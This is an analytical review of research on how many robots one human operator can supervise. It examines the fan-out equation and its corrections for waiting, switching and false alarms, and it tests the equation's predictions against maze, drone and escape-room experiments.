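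The combined speeds support the earlier point that slowing robots down can raise fan-out without getting more work done. Simple robots together covered about the same distance per second at all three speeds, although fan-out was nearly three times as high at the lowest speed as at the highest. Bouncing robots together covered 80% more ground at the highest speed than at the lowest, even though far fewer were moving. Distance is only a rough guide to progress in a search, and Olsen and Wood do not report how long the races took. But if the aim was to explore the maze quickly, the designs with the highest fan-outs were probably not the best.

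### How much of the agreement is arithmetic

The races are weaker evidence for the fan-out equation than they appear, because its three quantities are not independent. Olsen and Wood calculated interaction effort by dividing activity time by fan-out, so if interaction effort replaces interaction time, the equation must hold whatever people do. A theorem about queues shows what that quotient measures.

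Under Little's law, the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, illustrate it with a wine cellar. If the cellar holds 160 bottles on average and the owner buys 96 a year, the owner can calculate that a bottle stays for an average of 160/96, or about 1.67 years, without recording when each one was drunk.

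In a maze race, the items are periods of robot activity. Each one begins when a command sets a robot moving, and ends when the robot stops or receives another command. Their average length is the activity time, and the average number in progress is the measured fan-out. Little's law then gives

FO = (starts per second) × AT,

and therefore

AT/FO = average number of seconds between starts.

Suppose a race lasts 600 seconds and a competitor gives 200 commands, each of which keeps a robot moving for 15 seconds on average. The robots move for a total of 3,000 seconds, so on average 3,000/600 = 5 are active. Interaction effort is 15/5 = 3 seconds, which equals the average time between commands, 600/200.

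Little's law holds even though the number of active robots rises at the start of a race and falls towards the end. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, proves that the law is exact over any finite observation period, even if conditions change, as long as only time within that period is counted. In the races, small discrepancies could still arise because the software counted the robots at intervals, and because averaging over runs does not preserve the quotient exactly.

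Little and Graves point out that the law is a theorem, so there is no need to test it with data from a factory. The same applies to the fan-out equation here. If the competitor in the example had ignored the robots for half the race and given only 100 commands, the fan-out would have been 2.5 and the interaction effort 6 seconds. The equation would still have held, even though no interaction had become harder.

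The races did establish that the time between commands stayed steady. In the first two competitions, people gave a command roughly every three seconds (the interval ranged from 2.69 to 3.38 seconds), even though activity time ranged from 4.36 to 24.18 seconds, a factor of more than five. They might instead have thought longer about each command to a planning robot, since more depended on it, or given commands less often once nine robots were moving.

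A steady interval between commands helps predict fan-out. Suppose a designer had tested only the simple robots at 35% density and assumed that people would keep giving a command every 3.06 seconds. Dividing the other activity times by 3.06 predicts fan-outs of 2.6 for bouncing robots and 4.7 for planning robots at the same density, compared with measured values of 2.94 and 5.11. At 22% density, the predictions are 3.7 and 7.9, compared with 3.36 and 9.09. All four predictions are within about 13% of the measured values. The designer would still need the activity times, which come from people using the robots.

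A steady interaction time does not by itself show that users spent equally long thinking during each interaction. Olsen and Wood expected smarter robots to save the user some problem-solving, and larger numbers of active robots to require more monitoring and switching. In the races, people kept more of the smarter robots moving, so the two effects occurred together and may have roughly cancelled out.

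The interval equals the interaction time if the user is always busy and gives exactly one command per visit. The surplus of robots helps with the first condition. With 18 robots and an average of no more than about nine moving, one was usually standing still, so a competitor who wanted to win had little reason to pause. The second condition is more doubtful. If a user gets a robot around a rock with three quick commands, that counts as three starts in one visit, and the measured interaction effort is only a third of the time the user spent on the robot.

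The same reasoning offers another explanation for the failures near a fan-out of 1. If a user works with a single robot, the time between starts is the time the robot moves plus any time it stands still, so it can't be shorter than the activity time. On the small display, simple robots had an activity time of roughly 5, judging by their fan-out and interaction effort. A user who stuck with one robot would have had an interaction effort of at least 5, even if the commands were easy to give. People may have done this to avoid scrolling across the maze to find another robot. If so, much of the 46% increase would reflect how long the robot ran rather than how long the user needed to instruct it.

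The result also depends on the choice of formula, and would have looked like a clear failure under an earlier one. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich proposed calculating interaction effort as NT/(FO − 1), and one of the ways they suggested measuring neglect time was essentially what the 2004 paper calls activity time. Applied to the first competition, that formula gives about 9.5 for simple robots, 4.0 for bouncing robots and 3.5 for planning robots, which are far from equal. For a fan-out of 0.89, it would give a negative number. However, the 2003 formula is meant for the size of the whole team, so AT/FO is the right choice for a count of moving robots.

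Testing the equation requires an interaction time from another source, such as the recovery curves of a single robot. The experimenter could then predict the fan-out and compare it with the number of robots people keep running.

### Plateaus in measured results

A count of active robots does not show whether the extra robots accomplish anything, so some researchers have compared results at different team sizes. In *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (2008), Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues had people run a simulated urban search and rescue with 4, 8 or 12 robots. Performance improved between 4 and 8 robots and got worse between 8 and 12. The operators' workload rose throughout, and each robot contributed less as the team grew.

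They describe this as consistent with earlier studies that suggest a limit of 8 to 12 robots for direct human control. But they tested only three team sizes, so the best number could be anywhere from 5 to 11, assuming that performance has a single peak. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) split the task into exploring the building and looking for victims. For the full task, they report the same pattern at the same three sizes in almost the same words, so this may not be independent confirmation.

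The decline beyond eight robots also raises a doubt about the active-count method. If four surplus robots can make the results worse, someone supervising 18 robots may keep fewer moving than they would with a smaller team. The count would then underestimate fan-out.

A larger body of data comes from a website where anyone could steer a swarm of simulated robots. Becker and colleagues recorded more than 11,000 sessions for less than three cents each, which makes it cheap to test many team sizes. But every robot received the same command at the same time, so people never had to turn from one robot to another. Neglect time and interaction time therefore do not apply to individual robots in such a swarm, and the results can't confirm or refute the fan-out equation. They do show how much the relationship between team size and performance depends on the task.

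In one game, players used between 1 and 500 robots to push a large hexagonal block through an S-shaped maze. The total force was the same for every swarm size. Becker and colleagues expected people to finish faster with more robots, but the best times came with about 130. They suggest this may be related to the relative sizes of the robots, the block and the obstacles. A peak in performance can therefore come from the geometry of the task as well as from the limits of the operator's attention.

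In another pushing game with 100 robots, people finished faster when the screen showed only the swarm's average position and spread than when it showed every robot.

In a third game, players had to arrange between 1 and 10 robots in a pattern, using an obstacle to separate them. Completion time rose roughly in line with the number of robots, and Becker and colleagues conclude that some tasks have no plateau. In this game, each extra robot gave players another position to fill. With five or more robots, the pattern also had a hole in the middle, which made it harder to form. The website recorded only successful attempts, which became fewer as the number of robots increased, so the completion times probably understate how much harder the task became.

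## Corrections for waiting, switching and false alarms

In Olsen and Wood's races, about half or more of the 18 robots were standing still at any moment, waiting for a command. The original fan-out equation has no term for that wait because it assumes that a robot gets help as soon as its neglect time runs out. It also assumes that switching between robots takes the operator no extra time, and that the operator attends to a robot only when it needs help. Later researchers have tried to correct the equation for cases where these assumptions fail.

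### Wait time

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) gives three reasons why an uncrewed aircraft or other robot may have to wait for help. The operator may still be working out what to do for it, may be busy with another robot, or may not have noticed that it needs help.

The time a robot waits while the operator thinks about it is already part of the interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add only the time it waits in a queue or unnoticed, which together make up the wait time (WT):

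FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

In the 2008 paper, the denominator is written as IT(WTI) + WT, where WTI is the wait during an interaction. The brackets mean that IT includes WTI, not that the two are multiplied. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) cite the same work before its publication and write the equation in the simpler form.

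Cummings and Mitchell define WT as the sum of all the separate waits, so NT and IT have to be totals over the same period. Averages per visit work equally well if all three are averages. Combining an average neglect time with a whole session's waiting would give a fan-out that is much too low.

For the hypothetical robot with a neglect time of 24.7 seconds and an interaction time of 11 seconds, the original equation gives a fan-out of about 3.2. If the robot also waits 5 seconds per cycle, the fan-out is 1 + 24.7/16, or about 2.5, so the operator can run two robots instead of three. A wait of 10 seconds lowers the fan-out to about 2.2.

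Cummings and Mitchell intend this as a more cautious upper limit, not as a prediction of exactly how many vehicles a person could control. They cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, three robots would keep the operator busy 92% of the time and two robots 62%, so a 70% limit would also allow only two.

### Why queues are different from unnoticed needs

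The wait-time formula is exact if the operator gets nothing else done while a robot waits. Each robot then uses WT + IT of the operator's time in a cycle of NT + WT + IT. Dividing the cycle length by that time gives a fan-out of 1 + NT/(IT + WT). The assumption fits an operator who is watching the screen but has not noticed that a robot has stopped.

The formula does not describe a queue, because while one robot waits, the operator is working on another, and that work is already included in the equation as the other robot's interaction time. Suppose the operator visits four of the example robots in turn, and each visit still takes 11 seconds despite the delay. In each 44-second round, a robot works for 24.7 seconds, gets attention for 11 and waits for 8.3. With a WT of 8.3 seconds, the formula gives a fan-out of 2.3, although the operator could run three robots with no queue.

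With five robots, the wait would be 19.3 seconds and the estimate only 1.8. The robots and the operator are the same as before, so the estimate would fall only because the experimenter provided too many robots. A queue in an experiment is good evidence that the team is too large, but including queueing time in the formula makes the limit look lower than it is.

### Four aircraft and four displays

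To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves, but people had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13.

Three people used each of four displays. The "manual" display listed the schedule in a table, and the "passive" display showed it as a coloured timeline. The "active" display also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at the same time and suggested changes. With the "superactive" display, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person stopped it within 30 seconds.

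Waiting during interactions averaged 81.5 seconds, apparently per session, and queueing averaged 35.0 seconds. Unnoticed needs caused far more waiting, averaging 263.7 seconds. They accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. Typically, the operator forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, or let an aircraft fly into a dangerous area without redirecting it. Since queues were a small part of the total, counting them twice probably did not distort these results much.

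In the busier sessions, adding wait time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The 36% reduction was for the superactive display, so unnoticed needs remained a problem even when the computer did much of the work. Any wait time added to the denominator lowers the estimate, so only the size of the reduction is informative. That size is uncertain because the estimate for each display comes from only three people.

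The method may also overstate how often people failed to notice a problem. Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed if an aircraft needed attention while the person was doing nothing else, and they started timing the interaction only when the person selected the aircraft. Someone who had seen the problem but was still thinking before clicking would therefore count as not having noticed it.

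When people had no particular task, they unexpectedly became preoccupied with the bottlenecks that the active display predicted and kept asking to change the times of attacks. Cummings and Mitchell think this made them lose track of the aircraft, which led to longer queues later. By the revised estimate, these people could not effectively control the four aircraft they had, a problem the original equation did not reveal. But a display that discouraged needless rescheduling might have let the same people control more aircraft, so this lower estimate is not a fixed limit on human attention.

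### The cost of moving between robots

Interaction time includes switching time, which is the time an operator needs to understand a robot's situation after turning to it. The measured interaction time therefore needs correcting only if it left out switching time, or if switching takes longer in a team than it did in the single-robot experiment.

If each visit in the example took just 2 seconds longer than in the single-robot experiment, the fan-out would be 1 + 24.7/13, or 2.9, and the operator could run only two robots.

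When Xu and colleagues chose the sizes of their drone fleets, they allowed 5 seconds for the pilot to grasp the situation before each take-off and each period of manual control. Without these allowances, their fan-out estimate would have been about 12.5 instead of 10.6.

The time lost to switching is hard to observe directly. Cummings and Mitchell's software recorded cursor movements and clicks, which showed when a person was working on an aircraft but not when they again understood what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell suggested that physiological measurements or a more carefully designed scenario might separate the two, but could not say how much of the waiting in their experiment came from switching.

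Whetten and colleagues credit Goodrich and others with extending the fan-out model to switching costs and mixed teams. Goodrich and his colleagues considered an operator who has to analyse video from every robot, and devised a test of whether one person can manage the team when switching costs are high. They established that these costs can be high and vary by task.

In a simulated game of capture the flag, people supervising four or eight robots acted faster when they repeated a task than when they chose to switch to a different one. They took longer to switch when the robots were more highly automated, but the number of robots did not affect the extra time that switching took. More automation can therefore increase interaction time as well as neglect time.

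If switching time depends on the kind of task, the total also depends on the order in which the operator visits the robots. Suppose two robots need new routes and two need someone to check their camera images. Switching between robots with the same kind of task takes 1 second, and switching to a different kind takes 4. If the operator alternates between the tasks, the four switches in a round take 16 seconds. If the operator does both routes and then both images, they take 10. A designer who uses an average switching time will miss this difference. The faster order may also leave one robot waiting too long.

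### When interaction time depends on the size of the team

If each visit takes longer in a larger team, as Olsen and Wood expect, interaction time depends on the number of robots, and the fan-out appears on both sides of the equation:

FO = 1 + NT/IT(FO),

where IT(FO) is the interaction time in a team of that size.

If the robot in the example takes 11 seconds to service when it is alone, and each additional robot adds 1 second to every visit, the interaction time is 10 + FO seconds. The equation becomes

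FO = 1 + 24.7/(10 + FO),

or FO² + 9 × FO − 34.7 = 0, and its positive solution is about 2.9. The operator can therefore run two robots. With three, each visit would take 13 seconds, so servicing the other two would take 26 seconds, slightly more than the neglect time.

The difference is larger for more autonomous robots. If the neglect time were four times as long, 98.8 seconds, the original equation would give a fan-out of 10.0, but accounting for interactions that grow longer as the team grows would reduce it to 6.9. A small error in a test with two or three robots can become large when a designer uses the result to plan a bigger team.

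The evidence that interactions grow longer is mixed. Olsen and Wood's speed test with bouncing robots suggested such an increase, but the result depended on how they calculated the averages. Crandall and Cummings measured interaction time more directly, by having 12 people each guide teams of 2, 4, 6 and 8 simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze and get out. Interactions were slightly shorter in larger teams, and the difference between two robots and eight was 2.34 seconds.

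The larger teams may still have been harder to manage. Crandall and Cummings treat the time spent choosing a robot as separate from interaction time, so slower choices would not have affected their figure. They also used a simulation to estimate which robot the operator should have helped at each point, and operators picked that robot less often as the team grew. This happened even though the interface marked robots that had reached their goals or were carrying an object without orders to leave.

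Neglect time changed much more than interaction time and was far longer in large teams. This was partly because people with only a few robots had time to interfere whenever one behaved oddly. With more robots, they usually let each one reach its goal. The larger teams also went after objects deeper in the maze, which took longer to reach. Applying a small team's neglect time to a large team would therefore have made the large team look harder to run than it was. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, similarly argues that neglect time does not separate the robot's ability from the operator's habits.

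The wait-time version gave similar estimates whichever team size Crandall and Cummings measured, because longer waits in the larger teams offset the longer neglect times. However, the estimates were all lower than the four to six robots with which people did best. Counting queues twice would make them too low. The comparison also uses two standards, since adding a robot can improve a team's score even if the robot sometimes has to wait, while the equation's limit is for robots that get help promptly.

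### Needless interactions and missed needs

An operator also loses time by attending to robots that don't need help. Mohan Rajesh Elara and colleagues extended the neglect tolerance model, which consists of the two performance curves and the times a designer reads from them, to include such errors. *Experimenting False Alarm Demand for Human Robot Interactions in Humanoid Soccer Robots* (Elara, Wijesoma and colleagues, 2009) introduced a measure called false alarm demand, which covers false negatives as well as false positives, and so includes more than needless requests for help. *False Alarm Metrics for Human-Robot Interactions in Service Robots* (Elara, Wijesoma and colleagues, 2010) discusses the broader category of erroneous interactions, which can cause accidents when robots work close to people.

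The basic effect of needless interactions follows from the operator's shares of attention. Suppose the operator spends F seconds per cycle on a robot that does not need help, and the robot carries on working meanwhile. The cycle still lasts NT + IT, but the robot now takes IT + F of the operator's time, so

FO = (NT + IT)/(IT + F).

In the running example, 5 seconds of needless attention reduce the fan-out from 3.2 to about 2.2. If the robot instead stops for those 5 seconds, the cycle also becomes longer, and the fan-out is 1 + NT/(IT + F), or about 2.5. This higher fan-out does not mean that more robots are working. If the robots also stand still during necessary interactions, the average number working at any moment is NT/(IT + F), or about 1.5, in both cases.

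A missed need instead leaves the robot stopped without the operator knowing. Cummings and Mitchell include this unnoticed waiting in WT, so a designer who corrects for both waiting and false alarms should count each missed need only once.

In the 2009 experiments, people controlled real and virtual humanoid soccer robots by teleoperation and with point-to-point commands. Elara and colleagues measured false alarm demand and performance, and the results were largely consistent with the extended model. It also estimated performance better than the original model when errors were common. Wijesoma, Calderon and colleagues used the approach to recalculate fan-out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010), again with real and virtual soccer robots. The estimates fell significantly in every experiment, under teleoperation and semi-autonomous control.

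The lower fan-out is weak evidence for the correction, because adding a demand on the operator's time necessarily reduces the estimate. The improved performance estimates are stronger evidence, since an added term could have made them worse. But they cover only one robot's performance, so they do not show that the new fan-out matches the number of robots a person can actually run.

The size of the correction also depends on the task and the threshold. Mohan, Wijesoma and colleagues (2010), in *Validating extended neglect tolerance model for human robot interactions*, compared two tasks and found more false alarm demand and lower performance in the more complex one. Two tasks are too few to establish their claim that false alarm demand is directly proportional to complexity. Elara, Calderon and Zhou (2011), in *Extended neglect tolerance model & human robot teams*, report that the earlier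 work set the threshold at 50% of peak performance, which they call a low minimum. A stricter threshold would change the neglect and interaction times, so a designer could not assume that the same percentage reduction applies.

### Measuring the corrections before building a team

A designer can measure part of the time lost to switching by giving the operator one robot and a distracting task, such as arithmetic, and recording how long the operator takes to start improving the robot's performance after returning to it. A second robot is a more realistic distraction, but with either one the designer still couldn't tell whether switching becomes harder with eight robots.

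The records of a single robot can also show how often it asks for help unnecessarily or fails to ask when it should, but not how people will respond to many such errors. Goodrich and colleagues point out that false alarms can make warnings much less effective. An operator who gets a needless alert every few minutes from one robot may check each one, but with ten robots, the same error rate per robot could lead the operator to ignore the alerts. False alarms would then not only waste time but also cause the operator to miss more robots that need help.

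An experiment with one robot can also estimate how long the robot's needs go unnoticed, as in the maze experiment by Goodrich and colleagues. This estimate is less useful for predicting the wait in a team, because Cummings and Mitchell found significantly more unnoticed waiting in sessions with more replanning, even with the same number of aircraft.

Queueing requires at least two robots. A designer who knows the neglect and interaction times can calculate the queues for robots with perfectly regular needs, as in the example with four robots. Real queues also depend on how often needs coincide and which robot the operator chooses first. An experimenter needs people running a team to measure these two factors and any increase in interaction time as the team grows, though the robots can be simulated.

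Each added term brings its own measurement error. Whetten and colleagues warn that estimates of neglect time and interaction time are already very noisy. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, unnoticed waiting had a standard deviation of 239.7 seconds, almost as large as its average. If the wait in the running example could be anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds, the corrected fan-out could be from 3.2 down to 2.2, so the designer still would not know whether to assign two robots or three.

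## Tests of predictions against measured teams

Noisy estimates of neglect, interaction and waiting times would matter less if the predictions based on them were still accurate. Testing this requires predicting a team's performance and then measuring it while people operate the robots. Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich ran such a test in 2003 with teams of three simulated robots, and their 2005 paper with Olsen describes the experiment again.

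### Three robots, predicted from the curves of one

The robots explored mazes and drove to goals, and the operator's map showed only the areas that robots had visited. Under point-to-point control, the operator chose a turn and the robot kept going until it could make it. Under region-of-interest control, the operator could place a marker anywhere on the map, and the robot planned a route to it. If the area around the marker was unexplored, the robot estimated which path was most likely to lead there.

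To draw the performance curves for both schemes, Crandall and colleagues had 13 people guide one robot, with arithmetic problems and a second robot as distractions. Each person did six five-minute sessions in worlds of three complexity levels, which depended on the number of dead ends.

These curves do not immediately give a prediction for a team, because an operator with three robots can divide attention among them in many ways. A high threshold for one robot leaves less time for the other two. For each threshold, however, the curves give the neglect time, the interaction time and the robot's average performance over a full cycle:

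average performance = (IT × average while attended + NT × average while neglected) / (IT + NT).

Crandall and colleagues considered every combination of these times for the three robots. They ruled out combinations that one operator could not manage, using total attention demand in 2003 and the stricter neglect-time test in 2005. They then chose the remaining combination with the highest average performance across the team. Both versions assume that operators divide their time optimally.

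Suppose a team has three robots like the one in the worked example, whose numbers are invented. With a threshold of 0.4 for each, the robots take up 92% of the operator's time, and their average performances total 1.74. Thresholds of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 take up 98% but give a total performance of only 1.72. Thresholds of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 would take up 107%, which is impossible. The best choice using the example's four thresholds is therefore 0.4 for every robot. The combination of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 would also fail the 2005 test, because the operator can leave the first robot for only 8.5 seconds and the other two need 26.

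The result is a percentage of perfect performance. Crandall and colleagues converted it into a completion time by dividing the average distance a robot had to travel by its predicted speed, which was the top speed of 30 inches per second multiplied by the predicted performance. For example, a robot with 3,600 inches to travel and a predicted performance of 40% would need 300 seconds.

### Zone defence

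A second group (23 people according to the 2003 paper, 24 according to the 2005 paper) then ran teams of three robots in the same worlds. They used four mixes of robot types, ranging from three point-to-point robots to three region-of-interest robots. Three goals were present at any time, a new one appeared whenever a robot reached one, and the session ended after nine goals. Each mix had 9 to 15 sessions at each level of complexity.

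As predicted, teams with more region-of-interest robots generally finished sooner. In the simplest worlds, the predicted times were also close to the measured ones. In more complex worlds, teams with two or three point-to-point robots finished much sooner than predicted.

Crandall and colleagues trace this to a difference between the two tasks. In the first group, each robot had its own goal. In the second, any robot could collect any goal, so people who had too much to do posted robots in different regions and waited for goals to appear nearby. If no goal appeared in a robot's region, they ignored that robot and worked with the others.

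These were also the cases in which the model predicted that two robots would do as well as three, because it treats a robot as surplus if the operator has no time for it. But the third robot was useful because the robots were interdependent, which violated the model's assumptions. A robot standing idle in the right part of the maze still shortens the trip to the next goal that appears there.

Crandall and colleagues emphasise that the predicted order of the four mixes was almost the same as the measured order, so a designer could use the method to choose a team. The order was not obvious beforehand, because the same researchers had found in an earlier experiment with ten people that less autonomous robots tended to perform better but required more work from the operator. However, each mix in the series replaces one more point-to-point robot with a region-of-interest robot, so the rest of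 the order followed once the curves showed which scheme did better when attention was scarce. A case in which the method predicted that a mixed team would beat both uniform teams would have been a harder test.

The completion times are a more demanding test, but they provide weak evidence. Crandall and colleagues note that the data are not statistically significant, and each average comes from so few sessions that a moderate prediction error could go undetected. The experiment's main strength is that the curves were measured with different people from those who ran the teams, so the predictions had to hold for new people as well as for three robots instead of one.

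### From one team size to another

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, instead measured whole teams. In their study, 12 people used 2, 4, 6 or 8 robots to collect objects from a maze. They asked whether data from a team of one size could predict the results of teams of other sizes.

To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that simulated recognising something in a robot's video. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the maze after eight minutes. Each person did six sessions, one with each team size and then a repeat of the first two. This gave 18 sessions per team size, except that a technical problem reduced the number with six robots to 17.

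People with two robots collected just under eight objects on average, and people with six or eight robots collected about three more. But the people with larger teams also left more robots behind, so the best scores came with four to six robots. Crandall and Cummings say the best team size depends on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. If robots were cheap, losing a few would matter less, so a larger team might be worthwhile. The score also gave no extra credit for objects deep in the maze, which larger teams collected more often, so it understates how much more work those teams did.

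Crandall and Cummings sort the possible measurements into three classes. Interaction efficiency covers what happens while the operator attends to a robot, and neglect efficiency covers what the robot does alone. Attention allocation efficiency covers how quickly and how well the operator chooses which robot to help. The original fan-out equation uses only interaction time and neglect time, which belong to the first two classes. Crandall and Cummings argue that a reliable prediction needs all three.

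The times came from the software's logs. Mouse activity showed when an interaction began and ended, and interaction time included about 1.7 seconds for choosing the robot. Neglect time ran until the robot reached its goal or the operator returned, whichever came first, so it did not depend on a performance threshold. Wait time was any time the robot then spent standing at its goal. The table shows the average times in seconds, along with three quantities calculated from them.

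| Robots in team | IT | NT | WT | 1 + NT/IT | 1 + NT/(IT + WT) | Robots at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.19 | 22.26 | 8.71 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 16.86 | 36.63 | 26.88 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 15.82 | 44.67 | 45.03 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 15.74 | 52.22 | 67.58 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

The last column is the average number of robots that were moving or receiving attention. It equals the team size multiplied by (NT + IT)/(NT + IT + WT). In a team of eight, about three robots were moving at any moment, one was receiving attention and four were waiting.

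The original equation gives a different answer for every team size, although the robots and the interface were the same. With data from the two-robot sessions, it predicts that one person can run two robots, and with data from the eight-robot sessions, four. Crandall and Cummings report 2.45 for the two-robot sessions, slightly more than their printed averages give, but the estimates still rise with team size because neglect time was much longer in the larger teams.

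The wait-time estimates are steadier but too low, and all round down to a single robot. The method from the three-robot experiment came closer, predicting a best size of three from the sessions with two, four or eight robots, and five from the sessions with six. Its predicted scores levelled off too early. It also could not predict a decline in large teams, because it assumes that performance stays level after its peak.

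### Simulating the operator

Crandall and Cummings suspected that the method's reliance on averages was part of the problem, so they built a simulation that used the whole range of values. They used the sessions with one team size to model how a robot performed with and without attention, how the operator chose the next robot and how long the choice took. They then simulated teams of each size and averaged 10,000 results for each prediction.

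The simulation's predictions of objects collected and robots lost both followed the trend of the real results but were slightly pessimistic. They were least accurate when the simulated team was very different in size from the measured one, especially when the measured team had two robots. People with two robots interfere more and choose between robots differently, so a model of their behaviour does not describe an operator with eight.

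Models built from the two-robot data reproduced the number of objects that two-robot teams collected to within the standard error. Crandall and Cummings take this as a sign that the models are robust. The match is a useful check that the models left out nothing important, but it is not a prediction, because the data came from the same sessions. The predictions for other team sizes also concerned the same 12 people, so the study does not show how well the method would work for a new operator.

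The measurements also showed where the designers could improve the system. Crandall and Cummings found that people who took longer to find a city tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.72, so helping operators to identify objects might do more for the team than better driving. With eight robots, people rarely interrupted a run, so the average neglect time of 52 seconds was mostly the time a robot took to reach its goal. A robot that could choose its next goal itself would not have to stop there.

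### What the robot can do and what the operator expects

The same robots had neglect times of 22 and 52 seconds, so neglect time depends on the operator as well as the machine. Perkins and colleagues therefore replace it with two quantities: the time a robot can work by itself and the operator's estimate of that time. Olsen and Wood had already noticed in 2004 that distrust affects neglect time.

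The robot's ability sets the potential fan-out, which is the most an operator could achieve under ideal conditions. In Perkins's dissertation, the actual fan-out falls further below that potential when the operator's pattern of attention is a poorer match for the robot's ability.

A simplified calculation, which is not the published model, shows why. Suppose an operator supervises four of the robots that run for 30 seconds and take 10 seconds to instruct, and can keep all four working by judging the 30 seconds correctly.

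Misjudging how long the robots can run unattended, in either direction, leaves roughly half of the team out of work on average. If the operator expects only 15 seconds and returns to each robot within that time, there is time for only two robots, and the other two stand idle. If the operator expects 60 seconds and stays away that long, each robot drives for 30 seconds, stands still for 30 and then gets 10 seconds of attention. On average, 4 × 40/70, or about 2.3 robots, are then at work.

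The calculation also shows how the original equation can give an impossible answer. Taking the 60 seconds between visits as the neglect time gives a fan-out of 7, although these robots can't support more than 4. Counting only the time until the robot stops gives 4, which is the potential fan-out but still more than the operator achieves.

### The escape room experiments

Testing the idea required knowing what operators expected at each moment, which earlier experimenters had not recorded. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two computer games built for this purpose. Both are based on escape rooms, in which players search for keys and clues to escape before time runs out.

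In the first game, the player sends robots across a flat map to collect coloured letters, which serve as keys, and take them to locks. Opening a lock reveals more keys or locks. During each interaction, the player estimates how long the robot will work independently. The robots travel in straight lines and meet no obstacles, so the software can calculate the true time by dividing the distance by the robot's speed. It also counts the active robots every second, and this count is the measured fan-out.

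Players cannot watch the robots continuously while attending to something else. On the overall map, they see only projected paths based on their own estimates, with timers counting down how long they expect each robot to last. This lets the experimenters separate attending to a robot from watching it. It also means that a wrong estimate hurts performance more than it would with many real interfaces. Crandall and Cummings's display, for example, marked every robot that had reached its goal, so an operator who had expected it to run longer could still see that it had stopped. The gap between potential and actual fan-out in the game may therefore be wider than it would be with good alerts, though alerts would help less with an operator who returns too early.

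The second game has walls and moving agents that get in the robots' way. The player can give a robot a queue of tasks, such as searching a room for a key of a certain colour and then taking it to a door. In some trials, the robots report when they run out of tasks or cannot find a path. If the player interrupts a robot, the software cannot calculate its true working time, so Perkins and colleagues estimate it by adding the time the robot has already worked to the time it would need to finish its projected path. They warn that this estimate may need calibrating if heavy traffic often forces robots to change their routes.

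In their first study of the new model, Perkins and colleagues found that it predicted fan-out better than the two most common older models, which both overestimated it. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) describes a follow-up in a new test setting with uncertainty in the surroundings, the robots' behaviour and the interactions. The new model was again more accurate. When the researchers calibrated the models for measurement error, the new model also kept an upper limit on fan-out, which the older ones lack. Perkins reports a significant advantage over the older models across three successive experiments.

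Potential fan-out is useful as an upper limit only if it is accurate, and it will be too high if the software overestimates how long a robot could have kept working. The active count also has its usual weakness of including robots that are doing the wrong task, such as fetching the wrong key.

The games also break the original equation's assumption that robots work independently, since one robot may have nothing useful to do until another has opened a door. Perkins and colleagues included these dependencies because they think real teamwork involves them, and because they wanted the player to devise the strategy, not just hand out tasks. But the dependencies make task saturation another possible cause of a low measured fan-out.

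### Commands to groups

The original equation assumes that each interaction helps one robot. If one command can start several robots, a designer can treat them as a single unit, but only while they behave alike. Perkins extends the new model to group commands and reports that it accurately predicts fan-out for both group and individual commands. Perkins concludes that operators need group commands to run very large teams, but that these commands make it harder to tell what an individual robot is doing (observability) and to influence it (directability).

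Suppose the robots that run for 30 seconds come in groups of five, and the operator needs 15 seconds to instruct a whole group. The original equation gives 1 + 30/15 = 3 groups, or 15 robots, compared with 4 robots if the operator instructs each one individually. But if one robot in each group gets stuck on every run and needs 10 seconds of separate help, each visit takes 25 seconds, and the operator can run only two groups, or 10 robots. If the operator ignored the stuck robots, the team would stay at 15, but three of them would do little.

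This invented example assumes that a stuck robot is easy to notice. If the display shows only the group's average position, the operator may not know that one has stopped and may overestimate how many of the 15 are working. To send one robot somewhere else, the operator also has to split the group, which creates another unit that needs attention.

### Why the equation can look both too low and too high

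In Crandall and Cummings's sessions with two robots, the original equation gave an estimate of 2.2, well below the team sizes that scored best. Perkins and colleagues found that the same kind of estimate was too high. These results are compatible because Crandall and Cummings compared the estimate with the size of the best-scoring team, in which some robots spent a good deal of time waiting, while Perkins and colleagues compared it with the number of robots active at one time.

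The data from the maze show both errors. At every team size, the equation's estimate is higher than the number of robots at work, by about 0.6 with two robots and 0.3 with eight. This follows from the definitions. If the operator attends to one robot at a time, N robots keep the operator busy for a share N × IT/(NT + IT + WT) of the session. Multiplying this share by the fan-out, (NT + IT)/IT, gives

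robots at work = FO × share of time the operator is busy.

The operator was busy about 74% of the time with two robots and about 93% with eight. Multiplying the two-robot fan-out of 2.2 by 74% gives 1.6 robots at work. Since nobody can be busy more than 100% of the time, the number at work can never exceed the fan-out calculated from the same session. Using the time a robot could have run, instead of the time it did run, can only raise the estimate, so it is no surprise that the original equation overestimates the active count. The better evidence for the new model is that its estimates were closer to the count.

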